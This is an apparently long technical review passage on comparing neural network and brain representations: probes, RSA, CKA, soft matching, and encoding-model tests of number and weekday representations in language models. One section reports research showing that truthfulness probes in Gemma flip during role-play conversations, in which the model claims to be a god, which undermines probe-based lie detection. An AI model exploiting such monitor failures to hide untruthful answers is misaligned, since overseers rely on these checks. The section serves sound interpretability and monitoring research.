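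With recordings of single neurons, the decoder's weights also show how a code changed. If some weights shrink to zero while others grow, different neurons now carry the information. If a weight changes sign, that neuron has reversed its preference. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*, which uses electrical recordings from the scalp, interprets the failure of two working decoders to transfer to each other's moments as a sign that different populations of neurons are active. Spaak and colleagues' results suggest that the same neurons could instead have changed their preferences.

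Encoding weights don't solve the problem of variable timing, because they too are averages over trials.

### Do probes keep working during a conversation?

In a language model, the counterpart of time is position in the text. A probe trained on short prompts may later be used on activations that follow many turns of conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a probe in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

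They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, appended both "Yes" and "No" to each, and recorded the activations at the answer. They trained a logistic regression probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation and asked the questions again after each turn. They scored the probe by its margin, the output for the factual answer minus the output for the non-factual one. A negative margin corresponds to a below-chance patch in a temporal generalization matrix.

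In the first conversation, the model was told it was "opposite day" and given examples of reversed answers. Within three turns, the margin for generic questions became negative. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a direction that marked factual answers with or without such prompts.

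The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
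|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The direction kept working for the generic questions, while the answers about one topic moved to the other side. This differs from the rotating code, because turning the whole code by 180 degrees would have reversed the generic questions too. In the monkey experiments, the cue was the same fact about the trial throughout, so failed transfer had to come from the format of the code or from the noise. In a conversation, the model may change which answer it treats as right. The probe may therefore still be reading the same variable as before, one that never exactly matched factuality.

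Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being played. Science-fiction stories, in which the pretence was explicit, had much weaker effects than conversations. Replaying a script that Gemma hadn't written had about the same effect as a conversation it had taken part in. When the model criticised its claims about chakras in one additional turn, the margin partly recovered but didn't become positive.

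The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. In another model, Qwen3 14B, opposite day also reversed the margin, but the model answered the consciousness questions too poorly for the researchers to test the longer conversations. They tested only a few conversations in all, so it is unclear how often reversals occur in ordinary use.

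Whether a probe still works later also depends on how it is fitted. Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels and instead searches for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes-or-no questions. Of 100 directions found this way, 70 were at least 90% accurate on generic questions with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of those 70 scored below chance even on generic questions.

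The researchers also tried to change Gemma's answers by pushing its activations along a probe's direction. They needed a new probe for this, fitted just before the answer, because activations at the answer come too late to affect it. With no conversation, the push made "yes" more likely. It had roughly the same effect in the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. Since activations play different roles at the two positions, this experiment doesn't test whether the first probe's direction influences the answers.

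These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe as a lie detector. Testing the probe during the conversation on facts whose answers are known is not a sufficient safeguard, because the supervised probe would have passed that test in both long conversations while misclassifying answers about the topic under discussion. Researchers could fit a new probe late in the conversation on some questions about the topic and test it on others to see whether the activations still separate true from false answers, but in a different direction.

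## How flexible should the fitted map between model and brain be?

A layer of a vision model may have thousands of units and a visual area thousands of voxels, but nobody knows in advance which units correspond to which voxels. Researchers therefore usually compare the two by fitting a map that predicts one from the other. Their choice of map determines which differences count. A very flexible map can make a poor model of the brain look good. Two healthy brains can look unalike if the map is very strict. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues point out in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) that the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex varies between people by up to a factor of two, so even two human brains have no neuron-for-neuron match.

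### From matched units to unrestricted maps

The table lists the main options. The last column gives the number of fitted parameters for a model with 100 units and a region with 100 voxels.

| Comparison | Differences it ignores | Differences it detects | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Order of the channels | Any difference between matched activity profiles | One pairing, no weights |
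| Soft matching | Order and number of channels | The same | 10,000 shares with fixed totals |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | Rotations and reflections | Some features being relatively stronger | 4,950 |
| RSA, CKA | Rotations and reflections | Some features being relatively stronger | None |
| Ridge regression | Rotations, and some stretching | Features that are weak or missing | 10,000 weights and a penalty |
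| Unrestricted linear map | Any invertible linear transformation | Information that a weighted sum can't recover | 10,000 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | Most differences in format | Missing information | 200,000 |

Most of these methods also ignore the overall level and scale of the responses.

One-to-one matching requires two populations of the same size. Soft matching removes this restriction by letting a channel divide its match among several partners. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compare it to shipping goods between warehouses. Each channel in one population holds an equal share of the stock, and each channel in the other needs an equal share. The match is the shipping plan that minimizes the total squared distance between the channels' activity profiles, weighted by the amount shipped between them.

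A simpler rule would pair each channel with its most similar partner, but this favours large populations. In Khosla and Williams's example, networks X and Y have three channels each and nothing in common, while Z has six channels that include a match for every channel in both. The simple rule gives X and Y a perfect similarity of 1 with Z, even though their similarity with each other is 0. Soft matching gives each of them a similarity of 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's channels have no counterpart in X and the other half have none in Y. A regression that predicts the brain from a large model has the same weakness as the simple rule, since it doesn't penalise the model for features the brain lacks.

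At the flexible end, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. By this definition, a photograph and any reversible scrambling of its pixels are the same representation, and an unrestricted nonlinear map with unlimited data would also treat them as the same. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise a related worry that, when matching networks to algorithms, lax constraints on the map may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

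### Four models of one region

The coloured shapes show how the maps differ. As before, *a* is 1 for red and −1 for green, and *b* is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Suppose a brain region has two channels, one responding with *a* and the other with *b*, and four models have two units each. For matching and rotation, the score below is the cosine of the angle between the region's and the model's tables of responses after the best alignment. For the other two maps, it is the share of the region's variance that the model explains.

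| Model's units | Matching | Rotation | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3*a*, *b* | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *ab* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third model matches the region under a linear map because the fitted weights can undo the factor of 3, as they did for 10*a* in an earlier section. A rotation can't do this because it preserves distances. In the region, a change of colour moves the activity pattern as far as a change of shape does, but in the model it moves the pattern three times as far as a change of shape does. If every channel has a noise variance of 1, a decoder can recover colour 99.9% of the time from the model and 84% from the region. A researcher who uses an unrestricted linear map treats this difference as unimportant.

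Ridge regression falls in between. Suppose we rescale the third model so that its total variance equals the first model's, and set the penalty λ to 4. The first model then explains 75% of the region's variance and the third only 59%, because the third model's shape unit is now weak and needs a large weight.

The options don't fall into a perfect order from strict to flexible. Khosla and Williams also use a version of soft matching that scores matched channels by their correlation. Correlation ignores how strongly each channel responds, so the third model would get a perfect score of 1.

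### Estimating and comparing distances in RSA

RSA compares distances instead of fitting a map, an approach the review *Representational geometry* calls the "representational dissimilarity trick". But researchers must still choose how to estimate the distances and how to compare them.

Noise makes simple estimates of distance too large. Even if two images evoke identical patterns, the measured patterns will differ a little, and squaring the difference always gives a positive number. The inflation varies between pairs of images if some measurements are noisier than others or share noise, so the distances can show a structure that comes from the design of the experiment instead of from the brain.

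Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, avoid this bias with a cross-validated measure called the crossnobis dissimilarity. With two scanning runs, it is

*d*ᵢⱼ = (*x*₁ᵢ − *x*₁ⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x*₂ᵢ − *x*₂ⱼ)

where *x*₁ᵢ is the pattern for condition *i* in run 1 and Σ is the noise covariance. With more runs, the researcher averages over all pairs of different runs. Suppose that a single channel responds equally to two images, but that noise creates a difference of 1 in the first run and −0.5 in the second. The squared differences are 1 and 0.25, while their product is −0.5. Over many experiments, such products average out to zero, the true distance. Individual estimates can be negative, which a true distance can't be, so researchers call them "dissimilarities".

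The next choice is how to compare the brain's dissimilarities with a model's. Cosine similarity ignores only their overall scale. Pearson correlation also ignores a constant added to all of them, and rank correlation ignores everything except their order. These measures can give opposite impressions of the same data. An earlier section compared code 1, with channels *a* and *b*, with code 2, which adds a third channel, 2*ab*. The cosine similarity of their squared distances is 0.78, which seems fairly good, but the Pearson correlation is −1. The pairs of stimuli that are furthest apart in code 1 are the closest in code 2. The cosine similarity is still high because all the distances are well above zero, which doesn't affect the Pearson correlation.

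Using recordings from mouse visual cortex, Schütt and colleagues found that the cosine worked better for identifying some areas and the Pearson correlation for others. Versions of these measures that account for errors shared between distances did better on average, but not in every area.

An even looser comparison ignores some differences in the distances between patterns. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a decoder can distinguish two patterns 6 units apart 99.9% of the time, so moving them to 8 units apart barely improves its accuracy. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023) therefore sets all small distances to zero and all large ones to the maximum, to emphasise which stimuli are neighbours. This method identified brain regions and network layers about as accurately as ordinary RSA, while removing some of the variation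 between individuals.

### New people and new images

A common way to compare two models is to score both for each participant and run a *t*-test on the differences. This test accounts for how much the result would vary with new participants, but not with new stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good across 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments on small samples of those stimuli. By chance, each sample favoured one of the models. As the number of participants grew, tests that treated only the participants as a random sample became more likely to find this chance difference significant. With 40 participants, they found a significant difference up to 60% of the time, although the intended false-positive rate was 5%.

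The remedy is to resample both participants and stimuli with replacement, a method called bootstrapping, and see how much the scores vary. (When a stimulus appears twice in a sample, the researcher leaves out its distance from itself, which every model would predict correctly.) But simple bootstrapping over both counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this with

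corrected variance = 2 × (variance over participants + variance over stimuli) − variance over both

where each variance on the right comes from its own bootstrap. Suppose that participants, stimuli and noise each contribute a variance of 1, so that the true total is 3. Resampling participants alone gives 2, because it includes the noise, and so does resampling stimuli alone. Resampling both gives 5. The formula then gives 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3. In the simulations, the correction was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 stimuli.

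RSA sometimes needs fitted parameters too. Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from a layer of AlexNet, with each voxel averaging over nearby units. Some analyses that ignored the averaging consistently picked the wrong layer, while models with a few adjustable parameters for it did much better. The researchers evaluate such models on held-out stimuli in held-out participants, because fitted parameters can overfit to either.

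Schütt and colleagues still see an advantage over encoding models. When both the model and the recordings have many dimensions, the data may barely constrain an encoding model's weights, so the result depends heavily on the prior placed on those weights.

### How similarity scores can mislead

A positive correlation between two systems' sets of distances is weak evidence that the systems work alike. Schütt and colleagues note that these correlations tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar images are similar in nearly all representations.

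Confounded stimuli can make the problem much worse. Dujmović and others showed in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022) that such stimuli can produce high similarity scores between systems that represent different things. For example, an experimenter might show two red circles and two green squares to one system that represents only colour and another that represents only shape. Each system gives one response to the circles and another to the squares, so the distances between stimuli correlate perfectly across the two systems. If the experimenter instead shows one stimulus for each combination of colour and shape, the correlation falls to −0.5. A stricter map wouldn't have helped with the first set of stimuli, because the two systems responded to it in exactly the same way.

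The opposite mistake is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the stimuli have symmetries, codes that work equally well can have different similarity matrices. During training, a network can drift between these codes, which changes its similarity matrix but not its function. This also happened in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry isn't obvious.

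### Centred kernel alignment and decoding

The usual linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Han and colleagues tried on known networks, takes the second-moment matrix of each system, with the average pattern subtracted, and treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = tr(*G*₁*G*₂) / √(tr(*G*₁²) × tr(*G*₂²))

where tr(*G*₁*G*₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if someone rotates one system's responses, shifts them all by a constant pattern or multiplies them all by the same number.

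Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that the CKA score measures how much the best linear decoders of two systems agree, averaged over every variable one might try to decode. In their construction, they assign each stimulus an independent random target value and fit a linear decoder to each system to predict those values, with a penalty on large weights. They then multiply the two decoders' outputs for each stimulus and add up the products. Averaged over all random targets and suitably normalised, this sum equals the CKA score.

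If the penalty is on the size of the decoder's output instead of its weights, the same procedure gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums in the two systems that correlate as strongly as possible. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either system doesn't change the CCA score, so the codes (*a*, *b*) and (3*a*, *b*) get a perfect 1 from CCA but only 0.78 from CKA.

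Two codes can agree closely on average even when a linear decoder can read the variable of interest from only one of them. Suppose one code has channels 3*a* and *b*, and another has 3*a* and *ab*, where *a* is colour and *b* is shape. Their CKA is 0.99 because the strong colour signal dominates both. But with a noise variance of 1, a linear decoder recovers shape correctly 84% of the time from the first code and only at chance from the second. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compare decoders for one chosen variable instead of averaging over all of them.

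They also compared this kind of average with the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after the best rotation. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders' outputs are close on average, but close outputs don't guarantee a small Procrustes distance if the codes differ in many dimensions. Suppose that two codes have no dimension in common and that we scale each to a total variance of 1. Their Procrustes distance is always 1.41. The average distance between their decoders' outputs is also 1.41 if each code has one dimension, but only 0.2 if each has 50 equally strong ones. (CKA would be 0 in both cases, because it is normalised.)

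*Representation Biases* describes how artificial networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how simple a feature is or how common it is in the training data. These biases could distort comparisons with the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each of many vision networks to fewer than 10 dimensions, the ones it shared most with other networks. This had little effect on the networks' representational similarity to human fMRI responses. Chen and Bonner conclude that a core set of shared dimensions mostly explains the similarity between artificial and biological vision. A high similarity score is therefore little evidence about the rest of a network's dimensions.

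### Choosing the map by its purpose

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that researchers use linear maps too automatically. The right restriction depends on what they want to find out:

| Purpose | Suitable map |
|---|---|
| Detect whether responses carry information about a variable | Any that predicts well |
| Simulate experiments with predicted brain responses | The most accurate available |
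| Compare feature sets | Restricted, often linear |
| Interpret the weights of individual features | Linear, and ideally sparse |
| Estimate what a downstream area could read | Restricted to plausible neural readouts |

The third purpose matters most for testing models. Suppose researchers want to know whether an early or a late layer of a network better predicts activity in a visual area. A powerful nonlinear map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, so the two layers would score about the same.

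Ivanova and colleagues argue that a common defence of linear maps, that a downstream area could compute a weighted sum, applies only to decoding, which goes in the same direction as the readout. Even there, no brain area reads signals from the whole scalp, as some decoders do. Real neurons probably read from few inputs and combine them nonlinearly, so a linear decoder can be too powerful in how many inputs it uses and too weak in how it combines them. For example, a linear decoder can detect the orientation of stripes from uneven sampling across V1 voxels that has nothing to do with how V1 neurons process orientation.

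The map can also need a nonlinear step because of how brain activity is measured. The fMRI signal is not simply proportional to neural activity, so a linear map may favour features that resemble the blood response over features that better describe the neurons. Ivanova and colleagues recommend building what is known about the measurement into the map, which adds a specific nonlinearity without making the map flexible in general.

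One proposal is to replace the choice between linear and nonlinear maps with a measure of complexity. Counting parameters is easy, but it treats a map that uses five of 500 features the same as one that uses all of them. Description length, the amount of information needed to write the map down, distinguishes the two, but researchers must first choose a coding scheme. A third option is to measure how many training examples the map needs to reach a given accuracy. This also helps show whether a model failed because it was wrong or because the experiment was too small. If two feature sets predict the brain equally well, the one that needs the simpler map may be the better account.

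### Do individual axes matter?

Khosla and Williams argue that a rotation should often count as a difference, a question that a measure of complexity doesn't settle. Artificial networks usually apply a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each unit's activity individually. This makes the axes that correspond to single units special, and separately trained networks might converge on similar ones.

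They tested this by training pairs of image-recognition networks and gradually rotating the activations of one network in each pair. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas it would have stayed the same if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in both early and late layers, and whether the networks differed in random starting weights, architecture or training images. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance can't detect this effect.

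Khosla and Williams then compared four networks with fMRI responses from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. Two of the networks were convolutional, one was a transformer and one was a hybrid, and all had learned to categorise objects. Which architecture appeared more like the brain depended on the map. With ridge regression, the networks ranked similarly in three visual pathways. With soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the transformer did. All four networks also fitted that pathway better than the other two, which researchers associate with functions such as guiding actions and perceiving other people.

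Soft matching gave the answer many neuroscientists would have expected, but this doesn't show that it was right. A match with an individual voxel is also hard to interpret, since each voxel pools many neurons and its axis isn't the axis of any single neuron.

### Calibrating the map on other animals

Thobani and colleagues decide how strict the map should be by comparing animals with each other. A good model of a mouse's visual cortex should resemble a typical mouse's visual cortex about as closely as other mice's do. So they look for the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They call this set the inter-animal transform class, and they also use it to compare animals with models.

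To test candidate maps, they need to know that the maps can match the same brain area in different animals without also matching different areas. For each set of responses, they compute

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and *b* is its average dissimilarity to other areas. Some invented numbers show why both extremes do badly:

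| Map | Same area, *a* | Other areas, *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Suitable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Too flexible | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear maps predicted one copy's activations from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, a smooth curve called softplus that each unit applies to its total input. The copies were almost linear transformations of each other before this step and less so after it, but the inputs to the next layer matched again, a pattern they call "zippering". They built a map that undoes the softplus, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies the softplus. It predicted almost as well as a seven-layer network trained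 on a million images, and it distinguished layers better. Soft matching did worse than linear regression at both prediction and distinguishing layers.

The results for real animals were similar but less clear. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the zippering map predicted other mice's responses best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching. In human fMRI data, zippering had no noticeable advantage over ridge regression, perhaps because voxels obscure the effect. Maps that forced most weights to zero were worse than ridge regression at both predicting responses and separating areas.

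The approach also requires predictions in both directions, since any animal should be able to stand in for any other. Suppose code 1 is the brain and code 2 is a model. A linear map from model to brain explains all the brain's variance, so the model looks perfect. But a linear map from brain to model explains only a third of the model's variance, because the brain lacks the channel for *ab*.

This affected a debate about a network called TDANN, whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike, as neurons in visual cortex do. TDANN had scored higher than networks without that constraint when its units were matched one-to-one with human fMRI responses, but ridge regression from the models to the responses barely distinguished them. Thobani and colleagues found that TDANN also scored higher under ridge regression from the responses to the models, which separated the models more clearly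 than soft matching did. They got a similar result when they revisited Khosla and Williams's four networks. Regression may therefore have failed to separate the models earlier because it predicted in only one direction, not because linear maps are flexible. In the mouse data, however, all the methods separated models about equally well when the two directions were averaged.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting responses accurately and identifying the right mechanism. Their evidence that the maps can identify mechanisms is mostly that they distinguish brain areas or layers, which is easier than distinguishing the right model from a similar wrong one. In Han and colleagues' experiments with known networks, ridge regression sometimes ranked the wrong architecture above the right one, although they predicted in only one direction. Predicting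 a model from the brain can also mislead, because electrodes record only a small sample of neurons. A model feature may look spurious because the neurons that share it weren't recorded.

The two teams disagree less than their preferred methods suggest. Thobani and colleagues accept the evidence that individual axes are partly shared, and they expect the best map to account for both this sharing and zippering. Such a map would mix units only within small groups, making it stricter than linear regression but more flexible than soft matching. They haven't built one yet and expect to need new methods to find the right groups.

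## Can a hypothesis about a network be tested by predicting its activations?

Han and colleagues predicted the activations of artificial networks from those of other networks. An encoding model's features can also come from a hypothesis about how the network does its task, for example that a language model represents the number 37 as a point on a line or on a circle.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) place encoding models at the middle of neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. For a cash register, the top level describes what it does, which is add prices. The middle level describes how it represents the numbers, such as in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and what steps it takes to add them. The bottom level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or silicon. The cases below are about the middle level.

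### From hypothesis to substitution

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a position in the input, such as layer 5 at the word "Monday".
2. State the variables and their functional form. "The layer represents the number" is too vague, because a line and a circle predict different activations.
3. Fit the weights on some inputs and predict the activations for others.
4. Compare the score with those of rival forms that have about as many fitted weights, and with a control such as the same form fitted to shuffled numbers.
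5. Run the network again, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and see what happens to the output.

The first four steps are the same as for a brain. The fifth is the substitution test, in which researchers replace the network's activations with predicted ones. If they insert the activations predicted for the current input, the output should stay the same. If they insert those predicted for a different input, the output should change to match that input.

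Hypotheses about representation are much easier to test in artificial networks than in brains. The same input gives nearly identical activations every time, so the noise ceiling is close to an R² of 1, and noisy recordings can't explain why an encoding model falls short of it. Researchers can also record every unit, and an intervention requires only another run of the network. *Representation Biases* adds that they can control the training, so they can build networks that they know compute particular variables.

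As with brains, the score applies only to the kind of inputs tested. A variable that explains nearly all the variance in a network's activations across a hundred short sums may explain very little across ordinary text.

### Digit sequences in recurrent networks

An early example is *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on sequences of up to six digits. Each network had an encoder, which turned the sequence into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder, which used the vector to write the sequence out again.

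Their hypothesis was that the vector is a sum with one term per digit, and that each term combines a "filler" (which digit it is) with a "role" (where it is in the sequence). In symbols, the predicted encoding is

*M* flatten(Σᵢ *r*ᵢ ⊗ *f*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is a vector for the digit and *r*ᵢ is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. With 20 entries in each, this gives a table of 400 products. "Flatten" puts the table into one long column, and *M* is a fitted matrix that turns the 400 numbers into 60.

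The fitting procedure learned the vectors and the matrix, but the researchers had to specify the roles. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, the role of the 4 could be "third", "last", both, or "comes after 2 and before nothing". It could also be a position in a tree that groups the digits, or the same role as every other digit, which would discard the order.

To test each option, McCoy and colleagues removed the encoder, inserted the predicted vectors and left the decoder as it was. They did this for networks trained to copy the sequence, reverse it or sort it. The original networks were almost perfect at all three tasks. With the predicted vectors, their accuracy was:

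| Role of a digit | Copy | Reverse | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 87% | 6% | 90% |
| Position from the right | 11% | 99% | 90% |
| Both positions | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Neighbouring digits | 28% | 18% | 88% |
| Position in a tree | 25% | 20% | 89% |
| Same role for all | 0% | 0% | 89% |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because both hypotheses have six roles and so are equally flexible. Networks that copy the sequence mostly count positions from the left, and networks that reverse it count from the right. The third hypothesis includes the first two as special cases, so its high scores are less surprising. For sorting, where the original order doesn't matter, a hypothesis that ignores order does about as well as the others.

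The method can also reject every hypothesis on the list. When the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional, no set of roles gave a copying accuracy above 18%. The network itself copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so it may have had no consistent way of storing order, or it may have used one that nobody tested.

McCoy and colleagues reported no R² for the digit sequences. For four networks that encode English sentences, they reported squared error as a fraction of the error from fitting the same kind of model to random vectors. Ignoring word order usually increased this fraction only slightly. For one network, SPINN, it was 0.25 without word order and 0.18 with roles from a tree. They then trained classifiers on SPINN's real vectors and fed them the predicted ones. How much the difference in error mattered depended on the task. On three tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film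 reviews, the classifiers gave the same answer as they gave for the real vectors about equally often with either set of predictions (74% and 76% on average). But on judging whether one sentence follows from another, agreement was 58% without word order and 76% with the tree.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models do arithmetic with dates. The prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is", with seven starting days and seven durations, or the equivalent with twelve months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday prompts right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Of the 144 prompts about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143.

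To see how the models represent the answer, the researchers regressed activations on explicit functions of the prompt, a method they call "explanation via regression". They start with a few functions, look for a pattern in what the regression fails to predict, add a function that describes the pattern, and repeat. In Mistral's layer 25, the main directions of variation showed no obvious sign of the answer. But after the researchers subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration could predict separately, the remaining activity formed a clear circle, with the answers in calendar order. The functional form for a circle of weekdays is

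cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)

where *d* is the number of the day, from 0 to 6.

Engels and colleagues also applied the regression to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Starting day and duration explained 95% of the variance in one layer-18 head, and adding the answer raised this only to 96%. In a layer-28 head, adding the answer raised it from 39% to 73%. They conclude that heads before layer 25 don't compute the answer, because adding it explains almost no more of the variance. Their results for months include an exception in layer 19, where adding the answer raised the variance explained from 40% to 66%.

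They report no held-out test for these regressions, which matters with only 49 prompts. Even if a head's output were pure noise, separate weights for seven days and seven durations would explain about 25% of the variance, so the 39% is less impressive than it looks. Seven more weights for the answer would raise the noise figure to about 38%. The jump from 39% to 73% is still much too large to be overfitting, which would have added about 10 percentage points.

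For the substitution test, the researchers trained a probe to read the starting day's position on the circle, instead of the answer's, from the activations. They then used the probe in reverse to find activations for a different day, and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with real activations for the other day. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components.

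A reversed probe isn't quite an encoding model. In the earlier heartbeat example, the best decoder subtracted channel 2 from channel 1. The smallest change that raises its output by 1 adds 0.5 to channel 1 and subtracts 0.5 from channel 2, but the real signal changes only channel 1. The weekday intervention evidently produced activations close enough to real ones to work, but we can't tell from the regression's R² how well it should have worked.

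GPT-2 also arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly. A good description of the activations therefore does not guarantee that the network can use them for the task.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The regression can't distinguish a continuous circle from seven separate points arranged in a circle, because the data contain only the seven days and both would give the same activations for every weekday prompt. Engels and colleagues looked for points in between by using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively, as they would if the circle represented continuous time.

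*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Exact times of day shifted the activations towards the neighbouring days by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the hour mostly in a direction almost at right angles to the circle.

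They then used prompts that ended just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activations at "Wednesday" along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Pushing them off the circle, in the direction that separated late times from early ones, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the layer 2 activations around the circle at a constant speed, the model's later activity changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This suggests that the model treats the days as seven separate states. The result also shows a weakness of R², which counts two errors of the same size equally even if one barely affects the network and the other moves it from Monday to Tuesday.

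### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with several circles. They studied sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models, mainly GPT-J, which got 80.5% of them right. Their hypothesis is that the activations for a number *a* are a weighted sum of nine functions:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

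The first function puts the numbers on a line. The pair with *T* = 10 puts them on a circle that repeats every ten numbers, so 37 and 47 are at the same point. A line and one circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix. They chose most of the periods by looking for repeating patterns in the activations. To fit the weights, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and then used linear regression.

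For the substitution test, they gave the model a sum with a different first number, *a*′ + *b*, and replaced the activations at *a*′ with the helix's prediction for *a*. If the helix contains the information required for the sum, the model's output should shift towards the answer to *a* + *b*. The table shows how much this raised GPT-J's logit for that answer (its score before conversion to a probability) in the layer where the substitution worked best. It also includes two other calculations that start from *a*.

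| Activations inserted | *a* + *b* | *a* × 1.5 | *a* ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations for *a* | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activations, and the polynomial, also with nine functions, had 37%. The helix still beat the principal components when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no real effect. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole layer.

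Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report the helix's R², but it can't be higher than that of the first nine principal components, which by definition capture at least as much of the variance in the activations as any other nine dimensions. Yet the helix had more effect on the sums than those components did.

For the other two calculations in the table, the principal components did better than the helix. When the model multiplies by 1.5, it evidently uses information about numbers that the helix leaves out. A researcher who had tested only addition would have missed this.

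The paper gives one R², of 0.997, for a straight line fitted separately to the number representations. Even this close a fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers from 0 to 99, which is too much for exact arithmetic. When the researchers added numbers using positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the helix. More than 70% of its wrong answers were off by exactly 10, as we would expect if it relied heavily on signals that repeat every ten numbers.

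The activations could still be described in terms of decimal digits. Any function of a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. The helix contains three of these five periods, so it is partly a special case of the hypothesis that the model has a separate vector for each last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal notation as a kind of helix. The evidence for the helix is that it needs fewer functions and works on numbers left out of the fit.

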